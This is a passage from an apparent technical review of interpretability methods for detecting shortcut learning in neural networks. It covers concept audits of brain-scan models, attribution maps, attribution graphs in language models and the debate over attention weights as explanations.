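The researchers then retrained the network on a sample of about the same size in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. With about 1,200 test participants, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the 3.3 points above 50% could reflect a weak signal. This accuracy is still far below the 70% reported for adolescents. Predictions for adolescents may also be less reliable than that figure suggests, since *Exploratory brain-wide analyses predicting binge drinking* (Visontay, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) found poor performance in a large cohort scanned at age 9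 to 10.

### A brain-age network and the probe's false suspects

The other audit examined a network that estimates age from a brain scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers hope the gap between estimated and actual age will reveal diseases that speed up brain ageing. The gap would be misleading if it reflected scanner settings or social circumstances.

ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the network's estimate to age and under 1% to the other concepts, leaving about 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status highest after age. To see which was right, Rane and colleagues took the top five concepts from each method, eight in all, and ran two tests on each concept. First, they compared the network's error on a matched control group with its error on participants chosen so that the concept no longer correlated with age. Second, they tested whether the estimate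 still depended on the concept given age and the other seven concepts.

| Concept | ICON share | Probe score | Change in error (years) | *P* value for dependence given age and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 0.4% | 0.001 | not possible | < 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.1% | 0.082 | +0.010 | < 0.001 |
| Alcohol use | 0.1% | 0.007 | −0.031 | < 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 0.1% | 0.000 | −0.069 | 0.48 |
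| Systolic blood pressure | 0.1% | 0.072 | +0.038 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | 0.0% | 0.072 | +0.024 | 0.011 |
| Sex | 0.0% | 0.108 | −0.002 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | 0.0% | 0.360 | not possible | 0.15 |

None of the changes in error was significant. The dependence test found three significant concepts, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age. This match depends on the significance threshold of 0.00625, which blood pressure narrowly missed. There is less evidence on employment status than on most of the other concepts, because the youngest age groups contained no retired people and the researchers could not build a test set in which employment and age were unrelated. They could use only the dependence test, which found no effect of employment status but does not rule one out.

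The 22% deserves more attention than the 77% because it is the part of the estimate that differs between people of the same age, so any useful brain-age gap would have to come from it. The audit found that the listed concepts explain little of this part, but did not establish whether it reflects disease, noise or an unlisted artefact.

### What a share of variance can miss

ICON's allocation rule is a convention, and another reasonable convention can give a very different answer. Suppose a network computes 2*a* + *b*, so it uses both numbers, and their correlation is again 0.6. The variance of the output is 4 + 1 + 2·2·0.6 = 7.4. ICON ranks *a* first and credits it with 2.6²/7.4, or 91%, of that variance, and *b* with the remaining 9%. If *b* went first, it would get 65%. The Shapley method, which averages over both orders, gives it 37%. Rane and colleagues chose their rule to reduce false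 positives, but it can give very little credit to a real shortcut that correlates with a stronger one.

The outcome column can also hide a shortcut. If a network responds only to an unlisted scanner artefact whose correlation with the diagnosis is 0.8, ICON would attribute 0.8², or 64%, of the output's variance to the diagnosis and report the other 36% as unexplained. An auditor could easily conclude that the network is mostly sound. The unexplained share indicates that something is missing but doesn't identify it, and may understate the effect of a missing concept that correlates with the outcome.

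ICON also assumes that concepts are encoded linearly, so the unexplained share includes both missing concepts and listed ones that the network encodes nonlinearly. Variance is also an unreliable guide to importance in hidden layers, so a small share there is weak evidence that a concept does not matter. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to report two independent features of its input. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but in the layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

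ICON's main limitation is that it is observational. It finds associations between labels and activations without changing anything. If the binge-drinking network measured brain volume, which differs on average between men and women, ICON would still have reported sex, because volume was not on the list of concepts tested.

### Tests that can settle a flagged shortcut

The most direct test for a visible artefact is to add it to an image or remove it and see whether the model's output changes, as Janizek and colleagues did with coloured ink. Auditors cannot edit a patient's sex or age in a scan as cleanly, so they usually have to change which patients they test on.

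One way to tell whether a network relies on a correlated concept is to test the unchanged network on patients for whom that concept no longer predicts the answer, as in the brain-age audit. If the network is less accurate on these patients than on a matched control group, it was relying on the correlation. This test requires enough patients with unusual combinations of traits, such as retired people in their forties.

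When such patients are too rare, a conditional test can use the existing data. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) uses only the predictions and labels to test whether the predictions depend on a concept among cases with the same true answer. In simulations with 1,000 cases, the test detected a concept that contributed about 4% of the predictions' variance at least 94% of the time. Spisak applied it to a classifier that diagnosed autism from brain scans and found that the predictions depended on the imaging centre, even after a standard correction for differences between centres. With thousands of cases, such a test can detect effects too small to matter, so the auditor should also report the effect size.

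Retraining on balanced data shows how much accuracy is possible without the correlation. But it produces a new network, so it gives only indirect evidence about the original, and balancing on one concept leaves other correlations in place. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5, with coloured noise that usually indicated the answer. On test images where the colour was uninformative, accuracy was 72%, and balancing the training data raised it to 88%. When they added a green cross as another clue and balanced only on colour, accuracy was 65%. Remaining shortcuts are less of a concern for the binge-drinking result, because accuracy fell so close to chance that another shortcut could explain very little.

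Even a confirmed dependence on age or sex may not be a shortcut, since ageing and disease can change an image in similar ways. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) examined this problem in six networks pretrained on medical or general images. Sharma removed the directions for age and sex from the networks' activations and retrained a simple disease classifier on the rest. The classifier got worse in all 12 settings. Sharma then repeated the test on pairs of diseased and healthy patients of similar age, so that age no longer predicted the diagnosis. If the drop in performance had come from biology common to ageing and disease, it should have remained.

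In most settings the loss disappeared or became negligible. In four, a small loss remained after matching on age, which would have looked like real biology, but it vanished when Sharma also matched on sex. Sharma concluded that the classifiers had used age and sex as shortcuts. However, the test may miss moderate overlaps. When Sharma planted a moderate overlap in the activations of a retinal network, the loss in area under the ROC curve (a standard accuracy measure) rose from 0.022 to 0.081 on all patients. The excess loss after matching was only 0.004, below the 0.005 that Sharma gives as the smallest effect the test can detect.

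## Attribution: which parts of the input or the network produced an output

Concept vectors and ICON can test only the concepts that an auditor has named and labelled. Attribution methods start from a single output, such as the score for "horse" on one photograph, and rate how much each part of the input or network contributed to it. For a photograph, the ratings form a map that highlights the pixels that contributed most. If those pixels lie on something irrelevant to the task, the auditor may have found a shortcut that nobody suspected.

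### From gradients to integrated gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. Multiplying it by the value of the input gives that input's exact contribution in a linear model without a constant term. In a neural network the output can level off, and then the gradient misses a real contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* gets no credit, although it raised the output from 0 to 1.

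Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input *x* with a baseline *x*′ that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and multiplies the average by the distance that each input has moved:

IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, as it should be. The scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. Usually 20 to 300 gradients along the line are enough to approximate the integral, and an auditor can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the scores with this difference.

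The choice of baseline can change which input gets the credit. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of its two inputs, min(*x*₁, *x*₂), and the input is (1, 3). From a baseline of (0, 0), *x*₁ is smaller along the whole line, so it scores 1 and *x*₂ scores 0. From a baseline of (1, 0), *x*₁ never changes. The output rises with *x*₂ for the first third of the line and then stays at 1, so *x*₂ scores 3 × ⅓ = 1 and *x*₁ scores 0. Both results satisfy completeness. Similarly, a black pixel in an image always scores zero against a black baseline because the two match, even if the network relies on the pixel.

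### Shapley scores and relevance propagation

Shapley scores come from the theory of dividing a payoff among the people who jointly produced it. The method switches the inputs from their baseline to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each input makes. In the example with a baseline of (0, 0), whichever input comes second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring their own answer to this one is somewhat subjective. They also point out that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs and far too many orders to try, so practical versions have to approximate the scores.

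Shapley scores also depend on what it means for an input to be absent. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes between filling in reference values and averaging over the values that usually accompany the known inputs. Suppose that in the toy network that outputs 2*a* and ignores *b*, both inputs are 1 and their correlation across the data is 0.6. With reference values that average zero, *a* gets 2 and *b* gets 0. With averaging over accompanying values, knowing only that *b* is 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 1.2. Adding *b* first therefore contributes 1.2 and adding it second contributes nothing, so *b* gets the average, 0.6, and *a* gets the remaining 1.4. An auditor who wants to know which inputs the network uses should avoid this second definition, because it gives credit to an input that the network ignores.

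Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. Each neuron *j* has a relevance *Rⱼ*, which it divides among the neurons that feed it in proportion to their contributions *zᵢⱼ*:

*Rᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* (*zᵢⱼ* / Σ*ₖ* *zₖⱼ*) · *Rⱼ*.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. Because the division depends on the network's internal structure, LRP can give different scores to two networks that produce the same output for every input, as Sundararajan and colleagues showed. Integrated gradients gives such networks the same scores.

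### The tag on the horse photographs

The best-known shortcut found with attribution is a classifier's use of a source tag to recognise photographs of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied LRP to two accurate image classifiers, a deep network and a Fisher vector classifier, which is an older kind of model that uses statistics of small image patches. On some horse pictures, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map centred on a source tag in the lower left corner. The researchers then found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset.

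The researchers edited pictures to test whether the Fisher vector classifier used the tag. Cutting out the tag significantly weakened the classifier's "horse" score and left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The researchers had used the map to decide what to edit, and the edits showed that the classifier used the tag.

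Reading maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar maps automatically. For the "horse" class they found four groups: horses with riders, tags on upright pictures, tags on wide pictures, and hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The grouping also revealed a shortcut in the deep network that they had missed when looking at its maps by eye. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the pictures square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

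Later researchers found the horse tag again with other models and maps. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports it for a network trained to treat horses as anomalies. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) took high relevance on the tag as confirmation that a deep network relied on it. That inference is safe only if maps rarely highlight things the network does not use.

### Maps that highlight what the network ignores

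One basic check of an attribution map is to replace the trained weights with random ones, or to train the network on shuffled labels, and make the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that hardly changes cannot show what the trained network learned. Adebayo and coworkers introduced these checks in 2018. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) recounts that some methods produced similar maps before and after the change. A method that passes does depend on the weights, but it may still highlight features that the network ignores.

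Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether attribution maps reveal a shortcut that a network has learned. They trained some networks to rely on a visible tag in one class of pictures, and others to ignore it. Adding the tag to pictures from other classes moved over 85% of them into the tagged class for the first kind of network, and under 10% for the second. They then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. On X-rays of hands, three gradient-based methods scored 0.65 to 0.67 for the networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.56 for those that ignored it. On photographs of dogs, the corresponding ranges were 0.71 to 0.79 and 0.73 to 0.77, so the maps barely distinguished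 the two kinds of network. When the shortcut was a blurred background, every method did poorly at revealing it.

They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions, and 3 among people who also saw an attribution map, TCAV scores or the most influential training pictures. Warning people about possible shortcuts lowered the median only for those who saw TCAV scores, which tested the right concept. Their median fell to 2, which meant rejecting the classifier.

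Bilodeau and coworkers proved a more general limit. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) describes the theorem as showing that a large positive score is not evidence that a feature is important for the prediction unless the auditor can assume something about the kind of model. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties. A network *f* with one input shows how a score can mislead. Completeness fixes the score at *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), where *x*′ is the baseline. If the baseline is 0, *f*(0) = 0 and *f*(2) = 1, the input 2 gets a score of 1 whether the output near 2 is rising, falling or flat. The score only compares the input with the baseline, so an auditor who wants to know the effect of smaller changes has to make them and observe the output.

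### A controlled watermark experiment

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution maps can distinguish a watermark that a network has learned to rely on from one that carries no information. They trained small image networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of 9,600 photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

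| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the first group of networks relied on the watermark. The researchers then made maps for test pictures with and without the watermark, using five methods, including integrated gradients, a gradient-based Shapley method and two versions of LRP. For each map, they divided the average absolute score inside the watermark area by the average absolute score over the whole picture.

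This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, regardless of how the network was trained. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained only 2 to 3%. An auditor who saw a highlighted watermark could therefore hardly tell from it whether the network had learned the watermark as a shortcut.

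The 3% figure leaves out the networks trained without watermarks. With those included, the training data explained 8 to 31% of the variation. This would not have helped the auditor, because the maps for networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark more importance than the maps for the other networks did.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly follow whatever stands out in the picture. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, also highlighted the watermark. They then retrained the networks with the colours encoded in reverse, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. The networks were about as accurate as before, but the bright watermark now lowered the ratio with the Shapley method and one version of LRP. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for the confounded and balanced networks. In a second experiment with animals and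 vehicles, the importance of lightness rose with the brightness of the test picture for four of the five methods, regardless of the training data.

A theorem by Taimeskhanov and Garreau helps explain the reversal. They proved that if a method is complete and linear and gives a score of zero to inputs the model ignores, its scores equal the gradient times (input − baseline), plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the remainder is small when the model is close to linear. With a baseline of zero, the gradient is multiplied by the pixel's value, so changing the encoding can change the map without changing what the network has learned about dogs.

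### How far the watermark result reaches

Clark and colleagues' experiment uses absolute values, which limits what it can show. Suppose the watermark covers two pixels. In a confounded network they might score +3 and +3 towards "dog", while in a balanced network they score +3 and −3. Both absolute totals are 6, but the signed totals are 6 and 0. For a complete method, the signed total is the watermark's share of the output, and it might separate networks that the absolute total cannot. The result still applies to the common practice of looking for bright regions on a heatmap while ignoring sign.

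A map that highlights the watermark may also be correct, because a network can use those pixels without treating the watermark as a sign of a dog. The networks trained without watermarks did worse when one appeared, so it did affect their outputs. The networks trained on balanced data may have used the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the animal underneath, an effect called suppression. In either case, an auditor would be wrong to infer a shortcut from the map.

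This criticism does not undermine the horse finding, because the evidence for it comes from cutting and pasting the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues' two models also produced very different maps for the same photographs. That would be surprising if the maps showed only what stood out in the photographs, although the models were of different kinds.

Attribution might also be defended on the grounds that Clark and colleagues tested only one network design and used each method's default settings. Pahde and coworkers have proposed tuning those settings. Clark and colleagues object that tuning requires knowing in advance which pixels should score highly, and an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut lacks that information. Sarpong and Commey argue that a score has meaning only relative to choices such as the baseline, and they want every study to report those choices. Reporting the baseline would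 warn readers about the effect of brightness, but it would not reveal which networks had learned the shortcut.

A more promising response is to build an intervention into the method. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) finds visual concepts such as "yellow beak" automatically and computes a concept vector for each from a difference of means. It combines a map of where the concept appears with an LRP map, then weights the result by how much the class probability falls when the concept's region is blanked out. This weight directly measures the network's response, but Sundararajan and colleagues noted in 2017 that a score may fall simply because the altered image is unlike those the network was trained on.

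### Shortcuts that appear only in the training pictures

A heatmap of a test picture cannot highlight something that is not in the picture. Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training pictures of sheep. On test pictures without the square, the network often mistook sheep for cows. Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, highlighted the sheep and did not show that the missing square caused the mistakes.

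They found the square by tracing the network's answer back to the training data. For each training picture, they computed the change in the network's weights that would reduce its error on that picture, then measured the cosine of the angle between this change and the one that would reduce its error on the test picture. The cosine is high when learning from one picture would also help with the other. They then mapped the gradient of this cosine with respect to the training picture's pixels. The most influential training pictures were of sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square.

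Bacha and George also tested such maps by their effect on learning, on a standard set of small photographs. They kept the 20% of pixels that scored highest in an influential picture, replaced the rest with an average colour, and trained the network on the altered picture for one step. The error on the test picture fell by 0.078 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083.

Adebayo and colleagues were less optimistic about ranking training pictures without mapping their pixels. They concluded that an auditor needs to start from an input that contains the suspected shortcut. The pixel maps may remove that requirement, but a test with one planted square, whose position the researchers knew, is weak evidence that they do. The method also needs the training data, which an outside auditor often lacks.

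### Attribution graphs in language models

In a language model, scores for the words of a prompt reveal little about the steps between the prompt and the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace contributions through the model's internal features. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, explain how the method works. It relies on a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates a feed-forward step of the model with a sum of a few active features:

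output ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + constant,

where *fᵢ* is the activity of a feature and *dᵢ* is the direction that it adds to the activation. Because the features simply add up, their contributions are easy to follow. Suppose a feature has an activity of 3, and each unit of its direction raises the score of the next token by 0.5. Its direct contribution is then 1.5. The graph links features to later features in the same way and ends at the score of one possible next token.

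The graph omits features that the transcoder missed and cannot separate features that the transcoder merged. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it does not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Because the graph ends at an output token, it can miss a concept that the model represents but does not express. In an example from Palit and colleagues, a harassment report quotes a toxic message, and the model then predicts the harmless word "removed". A graph for "removed" may not show how the model recognised the toxicity.

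Concept-targeted attribution instead ends the graph at a probe's score, to show which features made the concept decodable in a particular prompt. The researchers built both kinds of graph for the same prompts, then removed either the features that appeared in only one graph or those that appeared in both. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B, whose average probe scores before any removal were 102.5 for toxicity and 41.9 for truthfulness.

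| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the probe graph | −61.2 | 0% | −12.0 | 25% |
| Only in the token graph | −0.7 | 100% | 0.0 | 100% |
| In both graphs | −66.0 | 38% | −38.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that separate circuits encode a concept and generate the output. For toxicity, the first two rows support this conclusion, but the features in both graphs contributed at least as much to the probe score as those found only in the probe's graph, so the separation is only partial. The separation is weaker for truthfulness. In the smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features found only in the truthfulness probe's graph had almost no effect on the probe score. The selection also favours their conclusion, because the method had already scored the features missing from the token graph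 as unimportant for the token. The experiment measured only the next token, so a representation of toxicity that didn't affect that token could still affect what the model writes later.

The graphs can also show which features a probe depends on. One of the strongest features behind the truthfulness probe responded to place names, probably because the data included false statements such as "The Capital of France is Berlin". Another responded to personal names and academic institutions. The most informative feature for sentiment was about equally active on positive and negative prompts, so it seems to detect the type of text rather than the opinion. Probes built partly on such features could fail on texts about other subjects, even if they were highly accurate on the original data.

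## Attention inspection: what the weights show and what they leave out

Unlike attribution, attention inspection requires no extra calculation, because a transformer computes the weights every time it processes an input. The weights are easy to display as a heatmap over a text or an image. The brightest words or regions did not necessarily decide the output, though researchers have often assumed they did. A weight is only a position's share of the attention, and its effect on the output depends on what the position contains and on everything the network computes afterwards.

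### How a head computes its weights

An attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel. From the activation at each position, a head computes three shorter lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To gather information for one position, it multiplies the query there, entry by entry, with the key at each position *k*. The sum of the products, divided by the square root of the query's length, is the score *sₖ*. The head turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the value vectors:

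*αₖ* = exp(*sₖ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*sⱼ*), output = Σ*ₖ* *αₖvₖ*.

A token's contribution to an attention head's output is its attention weight multiplied by its value vector, so the weight alone doesn't determine the contribution. If a head attends to the three tokens of "dull film." and the full stop has a value vector close to zero, the full stop adds little to the output even when its weight is high.

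| Token | Score | Attention weight | Value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 1 | 0.114 | (6, 2) | (0.685, 0.228) |
| film | 0 | 0.042 | (1, 5) | (0.042, 0.210) |
| . | 3 | 0.844 | (0.01, 0) | (0.008, 0) |

Setting the full stop's value vector to zero changes the output only from about (0.74, 0.44) to (0.73, 0.44), even though an attention heatmap would show the full stop as by far the most important token.

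The weight on the full stop does affect the output, because it leaves only 16% for the other two tokens. If an auditor deletes that weight and rescales the other two to add up to 1, the output becomes (4.66, 2.81), more than six times as large. The full stop therefore affects the output here only through its share of the attention, and an experiment that removes a token has to specify whether it is testing the token's content or its share.

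Different attention weights can also produce the same output. If three tokens have the single numbers 0, 1 and 2 as their values, the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give 1. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proves that such alternatives exist whenever the number of tokens exceeds the length of the value vectors by more than one. For value vectors of 64 numbers, that means any text of more than 65 tokens.

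Naim and Asher propose keeping only the part of the weights that affects the output. This part is the same for all sets of weights that give the same output. It can contain negative numbers, although they argue that it never does and so can still be read as a set of shares. For example, with the values 0, 1 and 2 and the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), this part is about (0.68, 0.33, −0.02).

### The case for inspecting attention

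Attention weights are part of the network's computation, not an approximation fitted to it later. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) cites studies by Voita and coworkers and by Michel and coworkers that identified a few distinct functions among the attention heads of transformers. In early translation systems, the weights often linked each output word to the source word it translated. In protein models, attention between pairs of amino acids has matched known contacts, which are pairs that lie close together in the folded protein.

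In the translation and protein examples, researchers could check the attention weights against something they already knew, such as a correct translation or a measured structure. A match is good evidence that the attention pattern contains that information, but weaker evidence about why the network produced a particular output. Researchers began debating in 2019 whether attention weights explain a network's outputs.

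### Is attention an explanation?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and carry information forward. A single attention layer then combined the results into one list of numbers, which was used to produce the final answer. They reasoned that if the attention weights explained the answer, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and replacing them with very different weights should change the answer.

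Jain and Wallace found that changing the attention weights did not consistently change the prediction, and that the weights did not consistently agree with gradient scores. In one negative film review, the network gave a high weight to "waste". A different set of weights that emphasised "was" instead left the prediction at 0.01, on a scale where 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. Across the text classification datasets, the average rank correlation between attention and gradient scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

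One exception was detecting diabetes from hospital records. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights often changed the prediction greatly, probably because a few words in the record were decisive.

The correlations were much higher in a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer, between 0.65 and 0.81. In a recurrent network, the activation at "waste" also carries information from the surrounding words, so a high weight there does not apply to that word alone. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) trained recurrent networks to keep each activation close to its own word and concluded that this makes attention more credible as an explanation. The same problem arises in a transformer, where every layer after the first receives activations that earlier attention steps have already mixed across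 words.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They asked only whether the weights identify the most important inputs to the attention layer, whatever those inputs contain. In networks that weighted the sentences of a document, they deleted the highest weight, rescaled the rest and compared the result with deleting a random weight. Deleting the highest weight usually had more effect, but in 84 to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither deletion changed the decision. This doesn't show that the network ignored the deleted sentence, because documents often repeat the evidence.

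Serrano and Smith also deleted attention weights from largest to smallest until the network's decision changed, then repeated the test with an order based on gradients. In 10 of the 16 networks whose activations included context, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer deletions for more than half of the documents. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to how important each input is.

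In the main reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. An average film review in the data had 179 tokens, so many different sets of weights could give the same single-number output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an alternative explanation does not make the original one false.

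One of the four tests Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed was to train the network with equal weights on every word. When the task was sorting news articles, the network's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. Learning the weights made little difference there, so that task could not be used to settle the debate. On the diabetes records, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

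Another test was to train the network eight times from different random starting points, to see how much the attention weights vary from chance alone. They were fairly stable for short film-review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for that group less surprising.

They also imposed the recurrent network's attention weights on a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, the simpler network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the recurrent network's weights. Those weights evidently mark words that are useful for the task. But the test measures how useful the weights are to a different network, so it doesn't show that the recurrent network relied on those words.

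Finally, they trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. On all four datasets in this test, they found networks that classified about as well as the original with substantially different weights, which partly supported Jain and Wallace. These weights were usually less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. The simpler network usually performed poorly with these adversarial weights, scoring 0.503 on the diabetes records.

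Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone would use attention to find the inputs that mattered when attribution methods exist to do this. Attribution usually covers the whole path from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one point along it. This is a better argument against relying on attention than for trusting attribution, which has its own errors, as the watermark experiments showed. Bastings and Filippova still considered the role of attention heads worth studying. They also described work by Pruthi and coworkers, who trained networks to give little attention weight to certain words while still relying on them. An auditor reading an attention map could therefore miss a shortcut.

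Much of this debate concerned small classifiers with one attention layer, but attention can be equally uninformative in language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a model told not to use a particular word. Among the prompts where most failures occurred, the average attention weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when it did not. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), a small study, compared five kinds of intervention in a model's context and found that the one that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour. Both studies averaged attention over heads, so they could have missed a single head that affected the behaviour.

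### Gene regulation in single-cell models

Biologists have used attention to look for relationships that nobody has yet established. scGPT and Geneformer are transformers trained on gene activity in millions of individual cells, with genes in place of words. Some researchers take high attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

Kendiukhov (2026) tested this assumption, mostly on Geneformer, in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*. The main data came from experiments that suppressed one gene at a time in a human cell line and recorded which other genes changed. For each experiment, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention score with the suppressed gene. The AUROC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a gene that changed ranks above one that did not.

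Attention at layer 13, which Kendiukhov had selected beforehand using separate brain data, had an average AUROC of 0.704 over 280 experiments. The ordinary correlation between the two genes' activity in untreated cells did about as well, at 0.703. A gene's variance, meaning how much its activity differs from cell to cell, did much better, at 0.881. Variance contains no information about which gene the experiment suppressed, so it probably does well because some genes change easily whatever the cause. The variance figure came from only 151 experiments, but in a supplementary comparison on 269, variance scored 0.887 and the best attention layer scored 0.787.

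Kendiukhov tested whether attention adds anything to these simple measures. A classifier trained on each gene's average activity, its variance and how often its reading was zero had an AUROC of 0.895 over 559,720 gene pairs. Adding attention lowered the AUROC by 0.0004. Harder tests and a more flexible classifier gave essentially the same result.

In a line of retinal cells, attention clearly outperformed correlation, scoring 0.748 against 0.658. In experiments that activated genes instead of suppressing them, attention scored 0.55 and correlation scored 0.65. An auditor who compared attention only with correlation would have reached a different verdict in each of the three settings. Comparing attention with the simple measures gave a more stable result. In the retinal cells, those measures together scored 0.942, and adding attention raised the score by 0.0001.

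As the supplement explains, Geneformer's attention patterns do contain regulatory information, but it adds nothing to the properties of single genes for predicting the effects of an experiment. Attention in the earliest layer matched known physical interactions between proteins with an AUROC of 0.640, and layer 15 matched a database of known regulatory pairs with an AUROC of 0.750. About 97% of the association with known regulation remained after Kendiukhov controlled for the correlation between the two genes, so "co-expression" in the paper's title is too narrow a description of what the attention patterns contain.

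### What masking the heads proved

Kendiukhov also tested whether "regulatory" heads matter. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched the database of known regulation, then masked the top 50, which means setting their output to zero. This lowered the AUROC only from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not significant. Kendiukhov concluded that these heads make no causal contribution to predicting the effects of the experiments.

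However, the AUROC in these tests was calculated from Geneformer's attention weights, not from its output. The methods section does not include the layer these weights came from, but the score without masking equals the layer 13 figure. If they came from layer 13, changes after that layer's attention step could not affect the score.

| Intervention | AUROC (0.704 without intervention) | Could it affect attention at layer 13? |
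|---|---|---|
| Mask the top 50 regulatory heads | 0.701 | Only through heads up to layer 13 |
| Mask 20 random heads | 0.697 | Only through heads up to layer 13 |
| Mask 50 random heads | no significant change | Only through heads up to layer 13 |
| Mask all 18 heads in layer 14 | exactly 0.704 | No |
| Remove the feed-forward steps in layers 13 to 15 | exactly 0.704 | No |
| Remove the feed-forward step in layer 8 | changed by 0.005 | Yes |

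The exact zeros fit this reading. They would have occurred in any network, so they are not evidence that layer 14 or the later feed-forward steps are unimportant. Masking the top-ranked heads tests only those in layer 13 or earlier, and the match with known regulation was strongest in later layers. The results for random heads also don't support the claim that regulatory heads matter less than others, because masking 20 random heads lowered the score but masking 50 did not.

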